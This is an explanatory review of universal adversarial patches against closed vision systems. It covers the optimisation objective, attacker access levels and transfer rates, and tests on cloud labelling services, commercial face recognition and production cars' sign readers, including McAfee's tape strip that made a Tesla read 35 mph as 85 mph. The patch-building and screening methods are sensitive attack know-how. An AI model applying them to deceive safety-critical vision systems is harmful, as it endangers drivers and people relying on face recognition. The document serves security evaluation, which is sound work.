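# How much of a threat are universal adversarial patches to closed commercial and deployed vision systems?

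## What is a universal patch, and what makes a vision system closed?

A universal adversarial patch is a single pattern, printed or digital, that makes a computer vision model err on many different images. It is a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Most adversarial examples are made for a single image, but a universal patch covers a limited area of the view and ideally works whatever else the camera sees. One person can therefore design it and another can put it up in a place the designer never visited. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a printed sticker that led an image classifier to report a toaster on a table that held a banana.

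Vision models now read road signs for cars, pick out people in surveillance footage and label photographs for online services. The companies that make these products seldom publish the models inside them. Researchers have designed most patches on models that anyone can download, and a patch often loses much of its effect on models other than the one it was designed on. How much this loss protects the products is disputed, and the disagreement is largely about what an attacker can find out about them.

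### What the patch optimises

Making a universal patch is an optimisation problem. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Brown and colleagues use, the attacker looks for the patch *p* with the highest score *S*, where

$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{l,\,t,\,x}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y}\mid A(x,p,t,l)\right)\right]$$

Here *p* is the patch, defined by the colour of each of its pixels. The attacker repeatedly draws at random an image *x* from a large collection, a position *l* in the frame, and a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of size, that stands in for different viewing conditions. The operator *A* transforms the patch and pastes it into the image at the chosen position. Pr is the probability that the model assigns to *ŷ*, the label the attacker wants, when it receives the doctored image. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all the draws, so a patch scores well only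 if it works across many images, positions and transformations.

The attacker wants a high attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the goal is met. Each trial either succeeds or fails, so the success rate gives an optimiser no useful gradient. The attacker therefore uses the logarithm of the probability as a proxy, because it changes smoothly as the pixels change. An attack with a different goal needs a different term inside the brackets, such as a detector's confidence score for a person, which the attacker would try to lower. The averaging stays the same whatever the goal, and it makes the patch universal.

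A universal patch is easy to confuse with two related attacks. The first, a universal perturbation, is also a single pattern for many images, but it changes every pixel slightly. To use one outside the laboratory, an attacker would need some control over the camera or the captured image, whereas a patch only has to be in view. The second is a patch made for one image. The method in *IAP* (2025), for example, uses a map of the regions that influence the model's output to decide where to place the patch. Knowing the image in advance makes the attack much easier. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing one pixel of a tiny image, 0.1% of its area, fooled a classifier on most of the images tested, and they note that a universal patch has to be far larger to work reliably.

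An attacker can use the formula without knowing the scene where the patch will end up, but needs a model to compute Pr. An attacker without the target's model needs a substitute.

### Four levels of access

A vision system is closed when its maker keeps the model's weights, architecture and training data private. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with the architecture they determine the model's output for any input. Traffic-sign readers in cars are a typical example. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe them as closed-source by default and know of no effective general way to reverse-engineer them. Outsiders can still get outputs from some closed systems. Anyone with an account can use an online labelling service, and a driver can see on the dashboard which speed limit the car has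 read, but a passer-by normally cannot see a surveillance camera's output.

With *transfer only*, the attacker sends nothing to the target before the attack itself. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) explicitly requires zero queries to the target while the attack is being built. The attacker uses a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and computes its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change the surrogate's output. Averaging over several surrogates may help, but the calculation still uses no information about the target. The attacker can estimate the success rate beforehand only by guessing how similar the surrogate and target are.

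*Query access* lets the attacker submit images to the target and see the results. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks that see confidence scores from attacks that see only the final label. An attacker who sees scores can change an input slightly, measure how the scores change and so estimate the target's gradient without access to its weights. Under hard-label access, where the attacker sees only the label, a slight change usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker has to search for the boundary at which it flips. Many commercial services fall between these cases. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, give the example of Google's Cloud Vision, which returns scores for a handful of likely labels out of tens of thousands. Even with hard-label access, the attacker can try several candidate patches and keep the one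 that works.

An attacker who collects enough of the target's outputs can use them to train *a copy*, a model that learns to give the same answers. The attacker has the copy's weights, so they can compute its exact gradients and do the rest of the work offline, where the target's operator cannot observe it. But those gradients are useful against the target only to the extent that the copy reproduces the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and a copy can agree with the target on ordinary photographs without reproducing its mistakes.

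*The actual weights* give the attacker white-box access. The attacker can put the target's own probability into the formula, compute its gradients directly, and measure success on as many images as they like before printing anything. The patch no longer needs to transfer from another model. The remaining uncertainty is about printing, light, distance, and what the product does with the model's output.

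Attackers can combine these levels, for example by starting from a surrogate and refining the result with queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. The term "black-box" is used inconsistently. NIST applies it to attacks with query access, while the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls those "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks. A "black-box success rate" could therefore come from an attack that made no queries to the target or one that made thousands.

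### Fooling a frame and fooling a product

Success rates also measure different things. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, and the attacker may want a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, which allows two more goals. A hiding attack stops the detector from finding a real object, such as a stop sign with a patch stuck to it. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, for example by making it detect a roadside poster as a stop sign.

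For hiding attacks, the choice of measure can change the result a good deal. The common measure counts a pedestrian as hidden when no predicted box overlaps the true box enough, usually meaning that their shared area is at least half of their combined area. A person can therefore count as hidden even when the detector has boxed their head and shoulders, in which case a car would presumably still brake. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, which counts an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no box touching them. One existing patch, tested on a different detector from the one it was trained on, scored 52% by the common measure and 36% by the stricter one.

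Both of those are model-level results, meaning they concern the model's output for single frames. System-level success means changing what the whole product shows or does. A car tracks objects from frame to frame, plans a path and then controls the brakes, so an error in one frame may never affect how it drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this difference for stop signs. They filmed printed attack signs on a real road, recorded how often detectors missed them, and fed those miss rates into a simulated self-driving car. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71% of cases at model level, yet the simulated car stopped correctly in every run, at all three speeds tested. A frame-level percentage therefore cannot be read as the chance of an accident. The result does not prove that the car is safe, because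 the same researchers then redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind and raised the violation rate by around 70%.

### How weakly do patches transfer?

Transfer is the effect that a patch keeps when it moves from its surrogate to a different model. The usual assumption is that patches keep little of it. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) measured transfer in *TPatch*, using an unusual patch designed to stay harmless until a sound signal disturbs the camera's stabiliser and blurs the image. They built one version on three classifiers from the VGG family and another on three from the ResNet family, then tested each on five classifiers that they hadn't used to make it. Each trial used an image with the patch pasted in digitally, and counted as a success only if the model gave the attacker's chosen label with the blur and the normal answer without it.

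| Patch built on | Success on those same models | Average success on five unseen models | Range across the unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three VGG models | 94–96% | 38% | 32–49% |
| Three ResNet models | 91–92% | 46% | 26–52% |

The patches kept between two-fifths and half of their effect. The double condition for success probably makes these figures lower than they would be for an ordinary patch. But the test also raises them, because all eight classifiers were trained on the same public image collection, ImageNet, and a commercial model may not have been. A 40% success rate is weak for an attacker who needs the patch to work on a given day, but a 40% misreading rate would be alarming in anything that steers a car.

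More recent tests on classifiers give lower numbers. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), Kumar and Agarwal pasted ten ready-made patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a public set for testing robustness, into 5,000 images. Average success was 26% to 58% on the three models the patches came from and 0.7% to 12% on seven others. The two lowest figures belong to vision transformers, a newer type of network that the TPatch experiment did not include. These results are not evidence of a decline over time, because the patches are several years old and came from three small, dated networks. The patches also did more damage than the success rates suggest. Accuracy on VGG-16, one of the seven, fell from 78% to 46%, although the success rate was only 12%. Many images probably received a wrong label other than the intended one, and some of the loss may come from the patch covering the object. Adding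 ordinary image noise raised the success rate on VGG-16 to about 39%, so a clean digital test is not always the hardest for the defender.

Person detectors mostly show a similar pattern. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested patches made using YOLOv2, an early detector, on three much later detectors from the same family. With six earlier patch designs, the newer detectors still found 92% to 98% of the people. The paper's new design cut that to 64% and 67% on two of the detectors but left the third at 92%. A better design can therefore transfer much further than earlier ones, though unevenly. Results for vision-language models, which link pictures to text, vary just as widely. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a universal patch for infrared images transferred between CLIP-family models with average success rates of about 13% to 51%, depending on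 the dataset and the model used to make the patch.

Much of this variation seems to depend on how closely related the two models are. In the TPatch tests on detectors, success averaged 86% between two YOLO versions and 49% between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design. The usual explanation, as summarised by NIST, is that models trained for the same task have partly overlapping boundaries between their categories, so an input that crosses one model's boundary may cross another's. It is therefore fair to say that patches transfer weakly to models that differ a lot from the surrogate, but not to close relatives. Outsiders generally do not know how closely the model in a closed product is related to their surrogate.

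The same low transfer rates can support opposite conclusions about risk, depending on which attacker a product will face. Wang and colleagues, whose tests on production cars found far less success than laboratory papers had reported, consider transfer without queries the most realistic threat to commercial sign readers because those systems are closed. If they are right, weak transfer means low risk, because the tests measured the kind of attack the product will face. Suya and colleagues, however, class an attacker who cannot query the target as the one in the hardest position, and NIST considers attacks through a system's ordinary interfaces the most practical kind. If they are right, a transfer rate describes only the attacker with the least access and is little guide to what someone could do with an account, a purchased device or a leaked file of weights. Deciding which attacker to plan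 for requires knowing who can query a particular product, whether its weights sit on hardware that an attacker can buy, and whether anybody can download its backbone, the pretrained network that extracts features for the product's own model.

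## Do patches made on public models fool commercial image-recognition services?

The first paper on universal patches included a test on a commercial product. Brown and colleagues designed their toaster patch on five public ImageNet classifiers at once, so that it would have to exploit something they had in common. To measure transfer, they made another patch on four of the classifiers, pasted it at random positions into 400 photographs and tested the fifth on them. The patch was far more effective than a pasted picture of a real toaster, but this test was digital and used a public model.

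Brown and colleagues then printed the five-model patch and tried it on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app. The patch transferred to some extent, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the picture, more than in their banana demonstration. They suggest that it may have lost strength because they had not adapted it for printing. The trial suggests that a patch can transfer to a closed app, but they give no success rate or number of trials. They also do not report which labels the app returned. If a garish sticker fills most of the frame, an app is not clearly wrong to ignore the table behind it. The label "toaster" would therefore be strong evidence of transfer, but some other odd label would be weak evidence.

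### A large test on four cloud platforms

Much better statistics exist for a related attack, which alters the whole image instead of adding a patch. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested this attack on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. The study started from 200 photographs in ten ImageNet categories and 200 photographs of faces, which the services had to classify by gender. It applied 180 attack settings to each photograph. Each setting combined a surrogate model, trained in a particular way, with one of nine methods for computing the alteration. This produced 36,000 altered images for each task, all made without using the commercial services. Google offered no gender classification, so only the other three services were tested on that task.

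The table gives averages over all settings that used ResNet-family surrogates. An attacker who picked one of these settings at random could expect roughly these results.

| Platform | Objects: correct label lost | Objects: surrogate's wrong label returned | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
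| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Transfer was poor on average, but Mao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can get stable success rates by choosing well. Of the attacker's choices, the method of computing the alteration made the largest difference. Compared with the reference method, simple methods that alter the image in one step raised the object misclassification rate by seven or eight percentage points, while elaborate optimisers that look for a very small change lowered it by about five. Mao and colleagues also found that targeted attacks sometimes worked on every platform, although researchers had concluded from earlier laboratory work that these almost never transfer.

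The reference method is the most relevant to patches because it was a universal perturbation. It ranked in the middle of the nine methods on objects and among the weakest on gender. Using one pattern for many images therefore seems to have weakened the attack only slightly on objects and more on gender.

Choosing a surrogate was harder than choosing an attack method. More accurate surrogates did not clearly produce better attacks, although one might expect them to resemble a commercial model more closely. Surrogates that started from a model pretrained on all of ImageNet were about 5% more accurate, but on objects their attacks caused slightly fewer misclassifications and produced the intended wrong label slightly more often. No family of architectures performed best across the four platforms either. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that "similarity" between models is not a well-defined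 quantity. If so, the rule that patches transfer best between closely related models is little help to an attacker choosing a surrogate for a closed service.

Many of the errors behind these figures may come from degraded pictures and have little to do with weaknesses that the surrogate and the service share. Mao and colleagues also generated random noise, without using gradients, until it fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. These images caused errors in 39.1% of cases on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS, well above each platform's average in the table. Their misclassification rate also does not subtract the mistakes that a service makes on the unaltered photographs.

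### What counts as an error when the label set is unknown?

A laboratory classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so its answer is easy to check. Commercial labelling services are harder to check because they return several labels for each image and use different labels from the public dataset that supplies the test images. Mao and colleagues give an example of each problem from AWS. For a photograph of a baseball, the service returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but the label that the dataset counts as correct came third. For a picture of the digit zero, the service returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", which are all true, but not "zero".

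Their solution has two parts. For each platform and each category *c*, they wrote by hand a dictionary *M<sub>c</sub>* of acceptable labels, taken from the platform's responses to unaltered photographs. They also ignored any label whose confidence fell below a threshold *σ*, which they set at 50% for Google and AWS and at 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, where low scores are common. If *P* is the platform's response, a set of labels *l* with confidence scores *s*, then

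$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{there is some } (l,s)\in P \text{ with } s>\sigma \text{ and } l\in M_c$$

An altered image counts as misclassified if the service's response no longer matches the image's true category. The attack counts as producing a specific wrong answer if the response matches the wrong category that the surrogate model chose. A response can contain both the true label and the wrong one, so the table above has two columns for objects.

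The dictionary can inflate the error count by omitting acceptable labels, or hide real errors by accepting too many. Mao and colleagues accept "Sports" for a baseball, for example, so a service that no longer recognises the ball but still returns "Sports" counts as correct. They discourage readers from ranking the platforms by these figures, since a different choice of categories, labels or thresholds could change the order.

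Other researchers have used different rules to score whole-image attacks on Google Cloud Vision. *StyLess* (2023) counts any change in the top label as a success and reports a rate of 85.2% on 1,000 images. Under this rule, an attack on a photograph of a baseball would count if "Sphere" replaced "Sports" as the top label. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) requires a chosen label to appear anywhere among the ten that Google returns, and reports success on 342 of 500 images. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) also accepts the chosen label in any of the ten places. It reports success rates from 23% for parachutes to 61% for bulldogs, for which the label "Dog" was enough.

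The gap between 85% and Mao and colleagues' 23% shouldn't be attributed entirely to scoring, because the attacks differed too, and nobody can tell how much scoring contributed without the raw responses. A sound test would fix the acceptable labels and the threshold on unaltered images beforehand, and would report lost correct labels separately from new wrong ones. A patch test would also need a control in which an ordinary sticker of the same size covers the same part of the picture.

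### How far do whole-image results carry over to patches?

Patches and whole-image perturbations may transfer for similar reasons. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, found that existing techniques for improving the transfer of whole-image perturbations also improved the transfer of face patches. But the size of the change seems to affect the two differently. In Mao and colleagues' data, misclassification rose closely with the total amount of change to the image. A patch can change the pixels in its area by any amount, but Xiao and colleagues found that transfer first rose and then fell as they allowed larger changes within the patch. They attribute the fall to overfitting, in which the patch came to depend on peculiarities of its surrogate.

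Patches may also be less effective against labelling services because these services return several labels. A whole-image perturbation disturbs the evidence for the real object everywhere, whereas a small patch leaves most of the object unchanged. Brown and colleagues think their patch works because a classifier has to choose a single label, and so learns to pick the most salient item in the picture. They expected a detector to label the patch a toaster and still label everything else correctly. By the same reasoning, a service that returns ten labels may well report both a toaster and a banana. The extra label would be a serious failure for a shop that searches its photographs by label, but would hardly matter to a filter for prohibited objects, which would still detect the real object. Mao and colleagues' rates for lost labels are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate the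 effect of a small patch made with similar effort. Their rates for new wrong labels are a poor guide to how often a patch would add one, and could be too high or too low.

Someone who uploads an image to a labelling service can change any pixel in it, so they have little reason to limit the change to a conspicuous patch. In face recognition, however, the picture is often taken by someone else's camera, and the attacker can't edit the pixels directly.

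### Patches on commercial face recognition

A face-recognition model converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and computes how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the faces as the same person's. An attacker may try to lower the similarity to their own enrolled photograph below the threshold (dodging) or raise the similarity to a victim's photograph above it (impersonation). Because the system's answer is either yes or no, the attacker doesn't face the problem of unknown labels.

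Four groups have tested face patches on commercial systems in enough detail to compare. Xiao and colleagues digitally pasted patches shaped like eyeglass frames into photographs. Wang, Yao and colleagues made masks with an image-generating model and also added them digitally (*SAP-DIFF*, 2025). Yang, Liu and colleagues 3D-printed coloured pieces that volunteers wore on their faces (*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, 2023). Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues displayed patches on a smartphone that volunteers held to their faces in front of a commercial camera (*From Pixels to Reality*, 2026). All four built their patches on public face models, without optimising them against the commercial target.

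| Test | Target | Form | Sample | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Face++, Aliyun | Digital | 400 pairs of photographs per test | Impersonation: at most 35% and 20%. Dodging: at most 80% and 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, *SAP-DIFF* | Face++, Aliyun, iFLYTEK | Digital | Not stated for these services | Impersonation: 75.5%, 5.5% and 19.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Two phones and two access-control systems | Physical | 50 attacker–victim pairs on one device, 10 on each of the others | Impersonation: 23 of 50, then 6, 7 and 3 of 10 |
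| Leonenkova and colleagues | One face-recognition camera | Physical | 5 people, 125 trials per method | Dodging: 56% and 48% for two versions |

These rates are much higher than most of Mao and colleagues' averages, but the task was easier because each patch was designed for a particular wearer and, for impersonation, a particular victim. None of the figures in the table is a success rate for a universal patch.

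Plain disguise also explains part of the success of some impersonation attacks. As a baseline, Xiao and colleagues pasted the victim's eye region onto the attacker. This succeeded in 24% of cases on Face++ and 9% on Aliyun, while their best patches reached 35% and 20% on the same photographs. Optimisation therefore added about eleven percentage points on each service. The *SAP-DIFF* masks start from a blend of the two faces, and Yang and colleagues start from a reconstruction of the victim's features. Yang and colleagues' physical test compares volunteers with and without the printed piece but doesn't include an ordinary printed mask of the victim, so it cannot separate the effect of disguise from that of optimisation.

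Success depended as much on the target service as on the attack. When Wang and colleagues built the *SAP-DIFF* masks on a single public model, the masks succeeded in 3.5% of cases on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and none on Aliyun. Building them on three models together raised the rate on Face++ to 75.5% but left Aliyun at 5.5%. The researchers suggest that Face++ may use an architecture similar to one of their three surrogates, but this is a guess, and an attacker who cannot query the service would have to make the same one. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Aliyun was the harder service to impersonate someone on but the easier one to dodge. A strict similarity threshold would have this effect, because it rejects more impostors but also takes a smaller disturbance to reject the right person. Testing only impersonation or only dodging can therefore make a service look much safer or much weaker than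 it is.

Of the physical tests, Yang and colleagues' is the most serious for security, because the phones and access systems had depth cameras and liveness checks, and some also had infrared cameras. On the device tested with 50 pairs, the printed piece passed the recognition step in 33 attempts, and 23 of the 50 also passed the liveness check. The samples of ten on the other devices are too small to rank them. Yang and colleagues also tried the printed pieces on recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, where the average similarity to the victim rose from 9–24% to 75–84%. These averages are hard to interpret without each service's threshold for a match. So are the scores in a worked example from *RSTAM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), where one attacker in a printed eye mask scored 64–85% on five commercial services.

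In the most recent result, Leonenkova and colleagues found that the camera still detected the person correctly when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. The patch therefore caused the effect, not the phone covering part of the face. Three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials on the same camera. However, the 125 trials for each method used only five faces, and the gap between 56% and 48% may be chance. The attack also has modest practical value in the setting they chose, because an enrolled person who evades an access camera is not let in.

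### What nobody has tested, and how long a result lasts

Universal face patches can fool public models. Wang and colleagues used three public models to make *SAP-DIFF* masks for certain victims, then applied the masks to 500 other faces. The same models mistook those faces for the victim in 73%, 86% and 99% of cases. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues designed a universal forehead patch using one public model and found that it also fooled another. Neither result concerns a commercial service. Of these tests, only the 2017 Demitasse trial tried a universal patch on a commercial product, and it produced no success rate.

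General labelling services are still vulnerable to whole-image attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows several altered images that Google Cloud Vision labelled as the attacker intended, in one case as "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. Testing universal patches on the same service, with a few hundred images and an ordinary sticker as a control, would be cheap. Commercial multimodal models now do much of this labelling and need separate tests. Attackers who search by querying the service itself, as in the HardBeat attack, could succeed more often than any transfer figure given here suggests.

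Each of these results applies to the service as it was when tested, and some researchers do not report when that was. The operator of an online service can replace its model without telling anyone, and Mao and colleagues note that Amazon describes its service as continuing to learn from new data. The best impersonation rates on Face++, 35% in 2021 and 75.5% in 2025, cannot show whether Face++ became easier to fool, because the attacks were different, the second test has no stated sample size, and nobody outside the company knows whether the model was the same. Leonenkova and colleagues do report that they accessed Face++ in May 2025, ten months before their paper appeared.

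Silent updates may also stop an attacker's patch from working, and an attacker who never queries the service will find out only when they use the patch. But a new model could resemble the attacker's surrogate more closely than the old one did, so an operator cannot count on updates as a defence without testing each new version.

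## What happened when printed patches were tested on production cars?

Few researchers have tested printed adversarial patches on production cars, and most of them tried only one model. The main exception is a study by Wang and colleagues, who tested three published attacks on traffic-sign recognition in four recent models. This driver-assistance function uses a camera behind the windscreen to find road signs and shows them on the dashboard. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered it.

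### The test on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars (Cars 1 to 4) from model years 2023 and 2024. Car 1 reads only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 read only speed limits, and Car 2 reads both, which gave the researchers five sign-reading functions to attack. They used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Missing a stop sign may cause a collision at a junction, and 25 mph limits usually protect homes and schools.

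Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, using stickers on real signs. They looked for methods that had already hidden a printed sign from a model other than the surrogate. The three they found were RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE, which Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt each method from its paper, with advice from its authors. They used two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates.

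The researchers printed twelve patches, one for each combination of three methods, two surrogates and two signs. They tested each patch on every function that reads its sign, which gave 12 patch-function pairs for stop signs and 18 for speed limits. They tested each pair in three runs, driving at 5 mph on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to detect it. As a control, they drove past unaltered signs three times for each function, and the cars read the sign every time.

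A run counted as a successful attack if the car failed to show a stop sign before reaching it or a speed limit as it passed the sign, which is when the driver needs the information. This measures the whole system's response, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks mostly measured success frame by frame.

The signs were temporary, so no car could have got the right answer from a map. The low speed probably made the attacks harder, because most of these cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, and a hiding patch therefore has to work throughout the approach. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than five at 25 mph, so the same patches might succeed more often at normal speeds.

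### Two successes in 30 combinations

The table gives the number of successful runs out of three for each combination. The last column is the transfer rate that the original paper reported for the method on public models.

| Method and surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
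| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time. That is 6 successes in 90 runs, or 6.67%, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

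The gap between the two averages is only a rough guide, because the 6.67% is a share of drives past a sign and the 51.6% is the mean of three frame-level rates from separate studies. The highest of the three, 89.8% for FTE, also came from an easy test, since Jia and colleagues measured it on four public detectors that, as in the TPatch tests, shared their training data with the surrogate.

Checks by Wang and colleagues make it unlikely that the gap arose because they rebuilt the attacks badly. On the surrogates and at the distances used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%). In a separate outdoor test on six public detectors, the rebuilt attacks hid a stop sign in 39% of frames on average, so they could transfer. However, FTE's rate in this test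 was 36%, far below its published figure.

The published transfer rates did not predict which patches would work on the cars. FTE had the highest transfer rate on public models but failed in all 30 of its runs, while RP2 had the lowest and produced one of the two successes. The choice of surrogate model also had unpredictable effects, as RP2 worked on Car 2 only when built on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when built on YOLOv5. An attacker would have needed access to Car 2 to learn this, but with access could have found both working patches in an afternoon, since testing all the signs took the researchers a little over two hours per car.

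Both successes were against the stop-sign function of Car 2, and the same car read the 25 mph sign correctly despite all six patches made for that sign. Wang and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms. Such a detector would need stronger evidence to report a sign, so a patch could hide the sign by removing less of that evidence.

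UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, emphasised in its press release how cheap and easy such sticker attacks are. The release describes sign-recognition systems that miss real signs or detect signs that are not there. On production cars, however, the team had tested only whether patches could hide a sign, and nearly all the patches failed. The team's results for false signs come from public models.

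### What three runs can show

A patch that failed three times might still work fairly often. Suppose that it succeeds with probability *p* on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of three failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)³. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

Three failures in three runs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 63%. A patch that hid the sign on half of drives would still have a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. When every run succeeds, the same calculation gives a lower limit on the success rate. The table lists both limits for several numbers of runs.

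| Runs, all with the same outcome | If all failed, the true success rate could be as high as | If all succeeded, it could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |

These limits also weaken Wang and colleagues' conclusion that some commercial sign readers are much more vulnerable than academic models. Their evidence is that two patches, RP2 and SIB, succeeded in all three runs on Car 2, despite published transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. If SIB's published rate applied to each run, three successes in a row would happen about one time in ten, and the researchers had 30 combinations in which a similar result could occur by chance. The evidence from RP2 is stronger because three successes in a row would be rare at a rate of 18.9%.

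Wang and colleagues acknowledge the small number of runs but argue that more would probably not change the results, because the car examines the sign many times on each approach and still gave the same result in all three runs. The table of results partly supports them. If many of the patches worked about half the time, some of the 30 combinations would have produced both successes and failures, but none did. However, three drives with the same print, in the same light and at the same speed come close to repeating a single measurement, so they provide little evidence about dusk, rain or a faster approach.

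Wang and colleagues also state that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results do not vary. This is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation, but the limits in the table can be calculated without any variation. Thirty runs per combination would have lowered the upper limit to about 10%. They estimate that this many runs would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change too much for a fair comparison.

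The overall result is much more certain than the result for any one patch. Even if each combination counts as a single trial, two successes in 30 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 22%, well below 51.6%. The interval is somewhat too narrow because the combinations share twelve patches and four cars and so are not fully independent, but only a very large correction would make the car results consistent with the published rates.

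It is harder to say how well these four cars represent others. Wang and colleagues list five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but say they tested four of them. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts the sales of all five brands, including the one they did not test. Without that brand, the share based on their sales figures would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. The estimate also assumes that every car of a brand reads signs the same way as the one they drove.

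### Earlier successes on single cars

Several teams had fooled production cars before this study. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes drives around a test track in the Negev desert. The security company McAfee spent 18 months on attacks against a widely used camera from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and reported them in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). When Jia and colleagues introduced FTE, they also tried it on a car.

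| Test | Cars | Signs | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One, unnamed | Speed limits in km/h | Several laps at 30–70 km/h; number of signs not given | About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car |
| McAfee | Tesla Model S and Model X, both 2016 | 35 mph | Repeated tests, listed in a separate document | The camera read 85 mph |
| Jia and colleagues | One, unnamed, 2021 | 40 km/h | One per attack | The car did not show the limit |

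Morgulis and colleagues' 40% is the most impressive of these results, but it applies to a carefully chosen set of signs. The researchers, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, altered the whole face of each sign in shades of grey, which is closer to doctoring a sign than putting a sticker on it. They generated about 1,500 candidates, displayed them on a television screen, photographed them from various angles and checked which ones fooled a second classifier. About 100 did so reliably, and the team chose some of these by hand for printing. They had expected fewer than 5% of their attacks to transfer to the car.

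Screening candidates this way needs no access to the target, and it may raise the success rate considerably. Morgulis and colleagues did not print a random sample of the rejected signs for comparison, so the size of the gain is unknown. Wang and colleagues report no such screening. Their 6.67% is therefore a reasonable estimate for someone who builds one patch by a published method, but it could be too low for an attacker who makes hundreds and discards most.

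The two studies also count success differently. When the car in the desert displayed no sign, Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure, because ignoring a manipulated sign is a sensible response. Wang and colleagues would have recorded a success, because the driver did not see the limit. Under their rule, the 40% would stay the same or rise. Some signs also unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success.

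The McAfee test is the best known of the three, partly because the car acted on the error. McAfee's researchers started with stickers designed to fool their own image classifier, which also misled the Mobileye camera in the two Teslas. They then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would stop working. A single short strip of black tape was still enough, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph before the driver braked.

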